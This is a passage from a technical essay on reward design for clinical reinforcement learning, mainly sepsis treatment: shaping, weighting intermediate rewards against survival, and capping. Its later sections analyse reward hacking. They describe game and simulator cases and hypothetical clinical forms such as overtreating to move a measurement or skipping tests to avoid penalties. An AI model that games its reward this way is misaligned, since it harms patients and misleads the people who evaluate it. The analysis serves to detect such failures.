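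In intensive care, the same mistake could give a patient who dies a higher total reward than one who survives. Suppose the score is mean arterial pressure in mm Hg, the final reward is +15 for survival and -15 for death, and there is no discounting. Before subtracting the starting score, a patient who goes home with a pressure of 65 ends with 65 + 15 = 80 points. A patient who dies on very high doses of vasopressors, with a last recorded pressure of 100, ends with 100 - 15 = 85.

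Grześ shows that his earlier suggestion, dropping the extra reward on the last step, fails because the leftover score then comes from the second-to-last state. Instead, the score of every ending has to be zero or, without discounting, any number that is the same for every ending. With discounting, a nonzero number makes the total reward depend on the length of the stay. If every ending has a score of 10 and γ is 0.99, a course that stops after 5 steps gains 9.5 points and one that stops after 20 steps gains 8.2, which rewards the program for ending treatment early.

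An "ending" here is any point where a record stops, including a time limit. Raghu and colleagues' data stop 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so a designer who added shaping to them would have to set the score to zero at that point, even for a patient still in intensive care. The same state can keep its ordinary score when it occurs in the middle of another patient's record.

Some researchers break this condition on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks in which the only reward comes from reaching a goal. If the scores at the endings are zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper's method therefore keeps nonzero scores at the endings, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning. That may be reasonable in a simulator, where researchers can check the finished policy against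 the original goal. It is harder to justify with patient records, where researchers can't run the policy to make that check.

Because the score can depend only on the state, the state must contain all the information the score uses. Lu and colleagues' risk model used a summary of each patient's whole history, so a program using a score based on that model would need the summary in its state. A designer may also want to retrain the risk model while the program is learning. Bahrpeyma explains that the sum still telescopes if the score added on arriving in a state and the score subtracted on leaving it come from the same version of the model. A program that reuses stored records can recompute both scores in each step with the newest version, which avoids mixing an old departure score with a new arrival score and keeps the sum telescoping.

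### The best policy and the learned policy

The theorem applies to the policy a program would find if it had complete knowledge of how patients respond. A program trained on limited records may learn a different policy after shaping, even if the designer meets all the theorem's conditions.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a program with shaping makes the same updates as a program without it whose starting estimates are higher by Φ(s). For Q-learning with a table, the extra rewards therefore have the same effect as different starting estimates, which helps explain why they don't change the best policy.

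The effect of initial value estimates fades when a program can try every treatment many times, but it can last forever when the program learns only from patient records. Suppose doctors always gave norepinephrine in a certain state, its value there is 40, and all estimates start at zero. Without shaping, the program learns the value of 40, leaves the other treatments at zero, and recommends norepinephrine. If the designer gives that state a score Φ(s) of 60, the learned value of norepinephrine becomes 40 - 60 = -20, while the untried treatments stay at zero, so the program recommends one of those. Shaping also lowers their true values by 60, but there are no records from which the program could learn this. Starting every estimate at -Φ(s) would fix the ranking, but by Wiewiora's result it would also cancel the shaping. It is better to exclude treatments that doctors rarely or never gave,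 as batch-constrained Q-learning does.

Wiewiora's result also suggests that shaping has less to offer in offline learning than in games or robotics. A robot with good first guesses collects more useful data because it wastes less time on pointless actions, but a program that learns from hospital records gets the same data whatever its guesses are. The AI Clinician is an extreme case, because its designers computed the best policy for a model estimated from the records. The theorem applies to that model too, so shaping based on a score of its states would have left the recommendations unchanged and would not have eased the shortage of outcomes to learn from.

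Shaping can help more when a neural network estimates the values, since some targets are easier to fit than others. Ng and colleagues' theory suggests using the true value of each state under the best policy as the score. Klassen explains that all the best values after shaping are then zero, which should make learning easy. For a final reward of ±15 without discounting, a patient whose risk of death is f has a value of 15 × (1 - f) - 15 × f = 15 - 30f. A treatment that lowers the risk from 30% to 20% then earns 3 points immediately. If a patient with a 90% risk dies, the program loses only 3 more points at the last step, because it already lost the others as her risk increased. Riachi and colleagues likewise suggest using the estimated risk of death as a score.

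A risk model trained on past patients predicts risk under the care they received, not under the best policy, and may wrongly score vasopressors as harmful. Neither error changes the best policy if the intermediate rewards use the difference form. If starting norepinephrine raises the predicted risk by 10 percentage points, the program loses 3 points of reward at first and gets them back by the end of the course. But the program has to learn from the records that the points come back, so a bad score can slow learning or lead to a worse policy.

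Learning can be slow even with a perfect score. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a program to find its way across a 25-by-25 grid, using the true best values as the score. When its starting estimates were zero, the program learned quickly but took longer to become stable. Starting at 0.01 solved that problem. With starting values of 1 or -1, the program had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

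They also point out that, when scores are positive, discounting can make the reward for a small improvement negative. With γ = 0.99, a rise from 60 to 60.5 earns 0.99 × 60.5 - 60, or about -0.1. The score would have to rise by more than about 0.6 for the reward to be positive. Early in training, when the program reacts mostly to immediate rewards, it may avoid a treatment that is slowly working.

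In offline learning, a designer has few ways to notice such problems. Bahrpeyma points out that a program limited to a fixed dataset cannot gather new experience to correct a misleading reward, and recommends scoring the finished policy with the original reward. For a sepsis program, that means evaluating the policy on estimated survival, without the lactate points.

### When survival is the wrong goal

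Müller and Kudenko note that shaping preserves the order of all policies, from best to worst, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It therefore also preserves every fault in the final reward. Shaping won't correct a final reward that counts a patient as recovered when doctors move her to an ordinary ward to die. Nor will it remove the incentive that discounting can create to delay a death by a few days.

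This can frustrate a designer who adds a measurement because it matters. Suppose two policies save equally many patients, but one leaves more of the survivors on dialysis. The designer includes kidney function in the score, hoping to favour the other policy. The program earns points when a patient's kidneys recover but loses them at discharge, when the score drops to zero, so the two policies still tie.

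Researchers disagree about whether that is a defect. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) studies sepsis treatment with the ultimate goal of low 90-day mortality. It adds rewards for changes in SOFA and lactate because mortality is a sparse and delayed signal. A researcher with this goal should want the guarantee. Xu and colleagues object that the guarantee is useful only if mortality already defines ideal treatment. Their medR reward uses differences in a health score and has no term for mortality.

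Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained programs to choose ventilator settings for covid-19 patients. They also look beyond survival, and name quality of life as the primary objective. Their final reward combines mortality, length of stay in intensive care and where the patient went after leaving hospital. They had too little data from after discharge to measure quality of life, so they used length of stay as a substitute, which is a weak one because an early death also shortens the stay.

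The objection is a good argument against rewarding survival alone, but a weaker one against shaping. A designer who cares about dialysis can include it in the final reward, as Roggeveen and colleagues did with the place of discharge, and then use shaping to help the program learn. The value judgement then stays in the final reward, where doctors and patients can debate it. With ordinary intermediate rewards, the goal also depends on coefficients that someone may have chosen for technical reasons.

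Shaping is unsuitable for things that matter to the patient while they are happening. A day of pain on a ventilator is bad even if the patient later recovers fully, but if the lost points are returned at the end, that day doesn't lower the total reward. A penalty for pain belongs in the original reward, where it can change which policy is best. Shaping is better suited to a fall in lactate, which patients have no reason to care about except as a sign of something else.

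If the designer drops the final reward and keeps only the differences, there is no original objective for the theorem to preserve. If every ending has a score of zero, all policies have the same return, so the rewards give no basis for choosing between them. If the endings keep their ordinary scores, the program maximizes the discounted health score at the end of the record, and the designer needs evidence that treatments which improve this score also help patients.

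## Weighing intermediate rewards against the final outcome

Most composite rewards in the medical literature are not built from changes in a score assigned to each state, so their intermediate rewards can change which policy is best. The size of this effect depends on the weights, which determine how many deaths a given improvement in patients' measurements can outweigh.

### What a point costs in survival

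Suppose the final reward is +15 for survival and -15 for death, and the designer adds 1 point for every four-hour step at which blood pressure is in range. If 95% of patients survive, the average final reward is 0.95 × 15 - 0.05 × 15 = 13.5. If 85% survive, it is 10.5, only 3 points lower. A policy that keeps each patient's blood pressure in range for four more steps (16 hours) therefore scores higher even if ten more patients in every hundred die.

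The exchange rate follows from the gap between the two final rewards:

survival given up = extra intermediate points / (reward for survival - reward for death)

Here one point is worth 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points of survival. A record with 18 steps can contain up to 18 points, worth 60 percentage points of survival. Discounting makes early points worth more, because the final reward comes later and is discounted more. With 72 one-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a point in the first hour is worth 6.8 percentage points.

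Published rewards differ widely in how much weight they give intermediate rewards relative to the final outcome. *Can one-step reinforcement learning guide optimal timing for PEG and tracheostomy* examines when to give patients with severe brain injuries a feeding tube through the abdomen or a breathing tube through the neck. Its reward is +5 for survival and -10 for death, minus 1 point for each day in intensive care and 1 for each day in hospital. A day in intensive care is also a day in hospital, so it subtracts 2 points. The table compares this reward with two from earlier sections, without discounting.

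| Reward | Event | Points | Gap between survival and death | Equivalent in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, sepsis | Lactate falls from 4 to 3 in one step | 1.52 | 30 | 5.1 percentage points |
| Raghu and colleagues, sepsis | SOFA falls by one point | 0.125 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Zhang, Diao and colleagues, brain injury | SOFA falls by one point | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 |
| *Can one-step reinforcement learning guide optimal timing for PEG and tracheostomy* | One day less in intensive care | 2 | 15 | 13.3 |

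At the last of these rates, seven and a half days in intensive care lower the score as much as a death does. Ignoring the smaller terms, a patient who dies after five days there scores -5 - 5 - 10 = -20. One who spends 20 days in intensive care and 10 on a ward, then goes home, scores -20 - 30 + 5 = -45. The study's sensitivity tests for feeding tubes also suggest that survival had little influence. Changing the penalty for a delay in eating moved the gap between the two best timings by about 29 points, while changing the reward for survival moved it by about 8.

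The study also raised and lowered all the rewards together by 50% and found the same ranking of timings. The ranking could not have changed, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number too. Testing the weights requires changing the ratio between rewards.

To tell from a list of weights how a reward function trades one component against another, the reader also needs to know the scale of each component. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (2026) gives its main group of simulated prescribers a weight of 1.9 for effective treatment and 0.1 for adverse outcomes, and warns against reading such numbers as a ranking of importance. If effectiveness ran from 0 to 1 and an adverse outcome scored -100, for example, the adverse outcome would subtract 10 points from the reward, while effective treatment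 would add at most 1.9.

### When the weight is too large

The best evidence that a wrong weight does harm comes from a simulator, where researchers can test a policy and count the deaths. In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa used a simulator in which a program decides whether to give a sepsis patient antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The patient goes home once all her vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. She dies if three or more vital signs become abnormal. The final reward is ±100, and the intermediate rewards are based on the vital signs. To imitate the shortage of outcomes in hospital records, the researchers hid the final reward in 90% of the simulated courses of treatment.

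The policies were scored on the final outcome alone. Ordinary Q-learning achieved a return of 2 when intermediate rewards had a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, its return fell to -8, worse than that of a policy trained only on the final outcome. The 10-point drop is equivalent to five more patients in every hundred dying instead of going home. This may be because patients have to come off treatment before they can go home, and stopping a drug risks losing the intermediate rewards for vital signs.

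With a good weight, Q-learning did about as well as the method Shirali and colleagues propose. So the vital signs contained useful information, but with a poorly chosen weight, ignoring them would have worked better. A designer working from patient records has no simulator in which to find the right weight.

### Using measurements only to rule treatments out

One alternative is to first use intermediate rewards to discard treatments that look poor, then choose among the rest by survival alone.

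In the first stage, the program learns a separate value of each treatment for each reward. The five rewards for the sepsis records were 90-day survival and the changes in SOFA and in lactate over one step and over two. The program then draws random weights for the rewards, uses them to combine each treatment's values, and draws one treatment, favouring those with high combined values. The number of repetitions is at least three times the number of treatments, so at least 75 for 25 dose combinations. If a treatment is never drawn for a given patient state, the program removes it for patients in that state. A setting called β controls how strongly the draw favours high values, and so how many treatments remain.

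In the second stage, the program learns again from the beginning with survival as its only reward, and can choose only from the remaining treatments.

Here is an invented state with three treatments and two rewards:

| Treatment | Value for survival | Value for lactate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A composite reward with equal weights gives A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.6, so the program would choose B, which is much worse for survival. Pruning removes C because A beats it under any weights. A and B remain because each is best under some weights, and the second stage chooses A.

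The first stage is harder than the example suggests, because a treatment's value depends on what the patient receives later, and the best later treatment depends on the weights. Shirali and colleagues handle this by drawing random weights at each update and using them to choose the next treatment. That treatment may not be the best one for any other weights, so the method tends to underestimate values.

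The policies were trained and tested on 20,912 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The estimates below come from weighted importance sampling, with standard errors based on ten random starting points. The doctors' return was 51.9.

| Method | Estimated return | Treatments left, of 25 | Doctors' choices still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning, best version | 35 ± 21 | 25 | 100% |
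| Batch-constrained Q-learning, best version | 51 ± 22 | not reported | not reported |
| Light pruning (β = 20) | 32 ± 12 | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| Moderate pruning (β = 40) | 41 ± 15 | 11.6 | 83.3% |
| Strict pruning (β = 160) | 66 ± 19 | 4.1 | 49.4% |

Conservative Q-learning, which the researchers combined with pruning, lowers the estimated values of treatments that are rare in the records. Adding pruning seems to improve the results, but only the strictest version outperformed the doctors, and by less than one standard error. Without discounting, its return of 66 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, compared with 24% under the doctors. The range within one standard error is about 8% to 27%.

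The strict policy agreed with the doctors on only 22% of decisions. If agreement were independent from step to step, about one patient in 1,900 would match the policy for even five steps, so very few records provide much evidence about it. Pruning did no better than conservative Q-learning alone on a second measure, how well the estimated values separated patients who lived from those who died.

In about half of the test decisions, strict pruning also removed the treatment the doctor had actually given. Shirali and colleagues point out that this is far better than chance, and that pruning mostly removed extreme doses and "incoherent" combinations, such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor. But that combination can be reasonable for a patient in septic shock who has already had her initial fluids, because the current guideline allows restricting fluids after that.

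The random weights still set an exchange rate between the intermediate rewards and survival. In the simulators, each intermediate reward had on average ten times the weight of the final one. With four intermediate rewards, the same setting would give survival 1/41 of the total weight and each of the others 10/41. The difference in reward between survival and death would then be 200/41, or about 4.9 points. A lasting one-point fall in SOFA would add about 0.73 points, because it counts once in the one-step reward and twice in the two-step reward. That is equivalent to a rise of 15 percentage points in the probability of survival, far more than under either of the composite rewards above that use SOFA.

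The first stage could therefore prune a treatment that saves lives but doesn't quickly improve SOFA or lactate, and the second stage would never consider it. Unlike pruning, potential-based shaping rules out this kind of loss in theory. Changing the pruning weights hardly affected the results in the sepsis simulator, which is reassuring, but vital signs directly determine survival in that simulator.

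### Capping the intermediate rewards

A simpler safeguard is to limit how much a program can earn at each step. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, did this for glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that reduce inflammation but also raise blood sugar and can weaken the body's defence against infection. Their program chose a daily dose for up to seven days. It learned from 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and the researchers tested it on another 372 from eICU. The reward is

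r = final reward + 0.1 × clip((SOFA - next SOFA) / 4) + 0.05 × clip((E - next E) / 100)

The final reward is +1 for survival and -1 for death. E is the amount by which blood glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL, and clip limits values to between -1 and 1. A fall of four SOFA points in a day earns the maximum of 0.10, and a fall of 100 mg/dL in excess glucose earns the maximum of 0.05.

The caps are meant to stop intermediate rewards from overriding survival, and for individual patients they narrowly do so. Seven days contain six daily changes, so the intermediate total lies between -0.90 and +0.90. A patient who dies can therefore score at most -0.10, and one who survives scores at least +0.10. With a seventh change, a patient who dies could score higher than one who survives.

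But a program maximizes the average reward over all patients, so intermediate rewards can still outweigh deaths, even if every survivor scores more than every patient who dies. The final reward is 2 points higher for survival than for death, so an extra 0.10 points of intermediate reward per patient outweighs nearly five additional deaths per hundred patients.

In practice the total will usually be well below 0.90, because both terms reward changes. Without clipping, the SOFA rewards add up to 0.025 times the net drop from the first score to the last. A patient who improves from 6, the median starting score in MIMIC-IV, to 0 earns 0.15. Clipping weakens this limit on the total, as tanh does in Raghu and colleagues' reward. Suppose her score jumps from 6 to 14 in a day, then falls to 10 and to 6. Clipping reduces her loss for the jump to 0.10, and she gains 0.10 for each fall, so she earns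 a net 0.10 with no overall improvement.

Per-step caps give much less protection when a reward depends on the level of a measurement, because the rewards add up across steps instead of cancelling out. Suppose a designer gives up to 0.15 points for each step in a target range over seven days. The maximum total is 1.05 points with daily steps, 6.3 with four-hour steps and 25.2 with one-hour steps, while the difference between survival and death remains 2 points. Keeping the total below 0.02 points, the value of one percentage point of survival, would require a cap of about 0.0005 per four-hour step. Designers who want a limit should therefore set it for the whole stay and divide it by the number of steps.

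Zhang, Liang and colleagues say they evaluated both this reward and one based on survival alone, but their main results contain only one set of estimated returns: 1.94 for the program and 1.84 for the doctors in MIMIC-IV, and 1.82 and 1.71 in eICU. These results therefore do not show whether the intermediate terms helped.

These values are also hard to reconcile with the reward. In MIMIC-IV, 38.6% of patients died, so the average final reward under the doctors was about 0.23. Even if every patient had earned the full 0.90 on top, the average would be 1.13, not 1.84. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.10 gap between the program and the doctors is weak evidence of a better policy.

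Comparing the two rewards would have been useful because the program gave steroids less often than the doctors did. On the first day in eICU, it treated 21.5% of patients, compared with 46.5% for the doctors. Both the glucose term and the familiar bias against treatments that sicker patients receive more often would lead the program to give steroids less often. If a program trained on survival alone had given them just as rarely, the glucose term could not be the reason.

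### Inferring the weights from doctors' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from treatment records. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used it to study how doctors took patients off ventilators and chose sedative doses in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*. Even if those decisions were optimal, the records cannot identify a unique reward, because two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have the same best policy and explain the decisions equally well.

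Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied the idea to fluids and vasopressors in 14,012 patients. They used three pairs of measurements: SOFA and quick SOFA, a shorter bedside version; mean arterial pressure and lactate; and blood oxygen and clotting time, which a separate model had identified as most important for mortality. For each combination of pairs, their method adjusted the weights and learned a policy.

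| Changes rewarded | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Two SOFA scores | 14.5% |
| Two SOFA scores, pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| Two SOFA scores, oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| Doctors' own treatment | 14.5% |

Adding the SOFA scores to the best combination made the estimate worse, so a reward that covers more criteria is not necessarily better. Changing which measurements the reward included shifted the estimate by up to 5.9 percentage points, almost twice the best policy's apparent advantage over the doctors.

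The mortality figures deserve little confidence. To get them, Yu and Huang grouped recorded decisions by estimated value and plotted the death rate in each group. They then estimated each new policy's return and read the matching death rate off the curve. This assumes that a policy that raises the return lowers mortality by as much as the curve implies. But the return consists of changes in measurements, and a drug can improve those without lowering mortality, as 546C88 did with blood pressure. The reported margins of about half a percentage point do not include this uncertainty.

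*Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) relies less on doctors' decisions. The designer proposes the weights, and the method changes them only as much as needed for the resulting policy to meet two conditions. The policy must not differ too much from what doctors did, and the records must contain enough similar treatment to evaluate it.

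The method was tested on taking patients off ventilators, using hourly data from 6,883 admissions. The reward had three penalties: for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for having to put the breathing tube back in, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. A naive designer might penalize only the long stay, with weights of 1, 0 and 0. This gave an effective sample size of 2.0, which made the resulting policy almost impossible to evaluate. The method changed the weights to 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, and the effective sample size rose to 13.3. The corrected policy was still much harder to evaluate than a policy with equal weights, which had an effective sample size of 79.9 before any correction.

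This test shows when a designer has left out something every doctor considers, but it can also preserve doctors' bad habits. Prasad and colleagues note that doctors tend to keep patients on ventilators too long, and the weights that passed their test mostly emphasized abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which also favours keeping patients on it longer. All the patients in their data left hospital alive, so these weights contain no information about how to trade any of the penalties against death.

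### Who should set the weights

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025), in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that reward design is what holds back reinforcement learning for clinical decisions, and that researchers should benchmark and publish it as a contribution in its own right. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, asks studies to record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, and to treat sensitivity to the reward as a main result. Zhao argues that if small changes in the reward weights produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with the reward rather than a winning policy. Roggeveen and colleagues found such sensitivity in their ventilator study, where 44% of the policies that scored well did poorly under other weights.

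Patients have the best claim to decide how bad lifelong dialysis is compared with death, because that is a question of values. How much to reward a fall in lactate is a question of evidence. If lowering lactate saves a life, the final reward already counts that life, and a lactate bonus counts it again. The only good reason for the bonus is that it helps the program learn, so its weight should depend on whether it does.

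Singh and colleagues reasonably object that most rewards in the field are analysts' proposals supported only by clinical plausibility, but the Medicare payment rules they use instead don't resolve either question. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* proposes computer-guided rehabilitation in which the clinician and the patient define the reward together, starting from the patient's goals. This suits rehabilitation, where there is time to talk and patients can say what they want. Patients in septic shock often can't, so someone has to ask comparable patients beforehand what they would want.

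People weigh rewards differently, and averaging their weights can hide the disagreement. The prescribers in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* fall into three groups, which weight the prevention of antibiotic resistance at 1.8, 2.0 and 0.2. All three groups share one policy, and its input doesn't identify whose patient it is treating. In effect, the policy learns from the average weight of 1.54, even though no group uses that weight.

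Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, simulate a system that learns how to balance the views of doctors and the community. It gives doctors more weight as the community's feedback becomes noisier, and the community more weight as the doctors' feedback becomes more biased. This makes sense for predicting an outcome, where one group can be closer to the truth, but it is a poor way to settle a question of values, because patients who express themselves inconsistently still have a claim to decide what happens to them.

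A designer can also leave the weight unspecified. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy propose reporting, for each treatment, the range of weights for which it is best. Suppose that with treatment A, 10% of patients die and 10% need lifelong dialysis, while with treatment B, 12% die and 2% need dialysis. Per hundred patients, B results in 2 more deaths and 8 fewer people on dialysis, so it is better for anyone who considers dialysis more than a quarter as bad as death. A doctor can ask a patient or her family whether they consider dialysis that bad, which is easier for them to answer than what weight a formula should use.

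Zhao warns against expressing a firm clinical prohibition only as a large negative reward, because a program can still choose the prohibited treatment if it expects the benefit to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the final reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and giving a drug to a patient with a known severe allergy carries a penalty of 20. That penalty offsets a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. If the program mistakenly estimates that the drug improves survival by more than that, it will recommend the drug. Removing the drug from that patient's list of possible treatments prevents this regardless of the program's estimates.

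## Recognising a policy that exploits its reward

After setting the reward weights, a designer still has to check whether the program earns its reward by helping patients. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds of failure. The program may score well on a flawed reward through behaviour that the rules allow but the designer did not want, or it may exploit a bug or gap in its environment even though the reward is reasonable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded programs for keeping a plane alive in a video game while shooting as little as possible, and some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. For a medical program, the environment is a simulator or a set of patient records, and gaps in the records can produce policies that look like reward hacking but have a different cause.

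### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the reward that the designer wrote with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. They call the two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

written return of A < written return of B, but true return of A > true return of B

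If no such pair exists, a program that raises its written return can never lower its true return. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms. Their numbers also work for an invented program that can protect a patient's lungs, kidneys and brain:

| True value of lungs, kidneys, brain | Written reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: lungs alone score 1 and kidneys plus brain score 0, but their true values are 1 and 2 |
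| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: lungs plus kidneys score 2 and the brain alone scores 1, but their true values are 2.5 and 3 |

A coarse reward can sometimes leave out an organ, or ignore differences between organs, without reversing any ranking. But this works only if the program protects each organ either in every patient or in none. In the first row, suppose policy A always protects the lungs and nothing else, while policy B always protects the brain and protects the lungs in 90% of patients. The written reward is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, but the true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that once a program can choose each treatment with any probability, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

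Potential-based shaping passes this test when every ending has a score of zero, because it keeps the ranking of the original reward. Almost no other clinical reward passes. Even a reward for survival alone is hackable if the patient also cares about avoiding dialysis. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, because the program may never find the policies that the two rewards rank differently. A designer therefore has to examine the policy as well as the reward formula to establish safety.

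*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in medicine could be the doctors' own. The written reward must correlate with the true reward across the states and treatments that occur under the base policy. A policy trained on the written reward is then hacking it if it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

In an invented example, the only decision is the dose of a vasopressor. The written reward is for blood pressure, and the true reward is for the patient's benefit.

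| Dose | Share of doctors' decisions | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| High | 1% | 2 | -3 |

Under the doctors' policy, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.62 and the average true reward is 0.46. A program that maximizes the written reward always gives the high dose, so its true reward is -3. The records contain too few high doses for the correlation to show how bad the written reward is. If doctors had never given a high dose, the correlation would have been perfect.

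This definition is closer to what a designer needs to know, since it rules out absurd rewards and sets a threshold for harm. But the threshold is low, so a policy that gives up most of a possible improvement to collect points doesn't count as hacking if it still does slightly better than the doctors. Applying the definition also requires knowing the true return of a policy that nobody has followed.

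### Why frequent rewards give more openings

Much of the worry about dense rewards goes back to a 2016 example from a boat-racing game, which Riachi and colleagues retell. The designers wanted the program to win the race, but it earned points for hitting targets along the course. Some targets reappeared in the same place, so the program circled there, hitting them repeatedly, and never finished the race.

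The program could collect points for targets repeatedly, early in the race and without finishing it. A reward for winning would not have had this loophole, because the program could collect it only once, by winning.

A policy can exploit its reward by repeating an action that earns a small amount each time. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, identify misjudging how small rewards add up as a common cause of reward hacking. They observed a version of this in a simulation where a robot has to water every tomato plant on a grid. One program learned its reward from 1,800 comparisons between attempts. The learned reward gave points whenever the robot entered a square with a tomato, although only the first visit waters the plant, so the robot stayed on one square. A clinical reward that gives points for every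 recovery but subtracts none for a relapse has the same fault.

Early rewards also affect the program's estimates after fewer passes through the records than the reward for survival does, so if training stops too soon, the policy may reflect mostly the early rewards. Finally, a patient whose blood pressure is in range earns rewards whether or not she ever leaves intensive care.

Rewarding only the outcome removes these opportunities for exploitation, but not all others. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of faulty reward, each with a clinical counterpart. A *misweighted* reward contains the right goals in the wrong proportions, as when one unit of lactate counts for as much as 12 points of SOFA. A reward with an *ontological* fault uses one quantity in place of another to capture the same idea, such as blood pressure in place of blood supply to the organs. A reward with a fault of *scope*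 is based on the right quantity, but measured over too small an area or too short a time. Even a coarse survival reward has this fault if it stops counting deaths when patients leave intensive care.

### Clinical forms and their signs

A program that earns a point for every step a patient spends in a target range can increase its return by keeping the patient stable in hospital for longer instead of moving them towards discharge. The sign is that return rises with length of stay while the share of patients who go home does not.

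To check whether a policy exploits its reward, a designer can split the return into its parts. Suppose two policies both save 85% of patients, which is worth an average of 10.5 points with a final reward of ±15, but one has a total return of 18 and the other 24. The 6 extra points come entirely from time in range. At one point per four-hour step, they amount to one more day. If patients also stay a day longer under the second policy, it has probably gained from the delay rather than from better control.

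Comparing lengths of stay requires a simulator, because the stays in patient records reflect the doctors' treatment. A designer who has only records can instead count how often, in the last hours before discharge, the policy recommends a vasopressor for patients whose doctors had already stopped it. The medR experiments provide some evidence that policies hold patients stable in this way.

A policy that exploits its reward may overtreat patients to improve a number. It keeps raising a dose after the measurement has reached a safe level, while measurements outside the reward get worse. A plot of recommended dose against blood pressure can show this. If the reward begins at 70 mm Hg and the guideline's target is 65, the warning sign is extra norepinephrine for patients between the two values and a lower dose once they pass 70. A policy that follows the reward's threshold this closely has probably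 learned the reward formula rather than what patients need.

The trials of 546C88 and of drugs for extra heartbeats showed that a treatment can improve a measurement and still kill patients, but in those trials doctors gave the treatment under a protocol. The evidence that programs do something similar comes from simulators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a covid-19 simulator in which the written reward covered health and economic outcomes but omitted the political cost of restrictions. The trained policy kept restrictions high even when few people were infected. Laidlaw and colleagues report a true score of -29.6 for such a policy, compared with -12.3 for the base policy. There is a well-founded argument that a program optimising a measurement could give real patients too much of a drug, but no one has yet observed this.

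**Avoiding tests that might show the patient is getting worse.** This form is also only hypothetical. Riachi and colleagues note that a program that chooses both tests and treatments could skip blood tests so that it never receives evidence of a worsening infection. Suppose a patient's lactate rises from 2 to 4. Under Raghu and colleagues' formula, a test that detects the rise subtracts 1.93 points, the same penalty as for a fall of 6.4 percentage points in her chance of survival. If nobody tests her, the record carries the old value forward and the program loses no points. The program has to avoid the test until the record ends, because a later test that detected the rise would trigger the penalty.

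The sign that a program is exploiting its reward is that it orders fewer tests as a patient's other measurements get worse, whereas doctors order more. Most sepsis programs cannot do this because they choose only fluids and vasopressors, but Riachi and colleagues describe one by Cheng and colleagues (2019) that orders laboratory tests. Its reward has separate parts for informative results, tests followed by a new treatment, cost, and rises in the SOFA score. The SOFA part could discourage testing even if the program isn't exploiting its reward. Doctors test severely ill patients more often, and those patients' SOFA scores tend to stay high, so the records misleadingly associate frequent testing with bad outcomes. As a safeguard, Cheng and colleagues had the program suggest any test that nobody had ordered in the past 24 hours.

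An off-policy estimate may not reveal that a policy orders too few tests. In Cheng and colleagues' evaluation, a policy that ordered tests at random 1% of the time appeared to gain more information than the doctors, who tested more often. Riachi and colleagues suspect that a poor model of the doctors' behaviour caused this result. Counting the tests a policy recommends is safer than relying on its estimated score.

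A policy that passes all these checks can fail them after the designer improves the program. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks, and five of them lowered the true reward. In four cases, the true reward fell suddenly as the neural networks grew. In a traffic simulator, for example, the written reward was based on average speed. Small networks let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept the other traffic fast but left the stopped cars stuck. Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the written reward stayed about the same. A designer who moves from five dose levels to continuous dosing should therefore repeat the checks.

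### Under-treatment of the sickest patients

Raghu and colleagues' policy recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. This well-known failure probably comes from the data, though it looks like reward hacking to avoid penalties.

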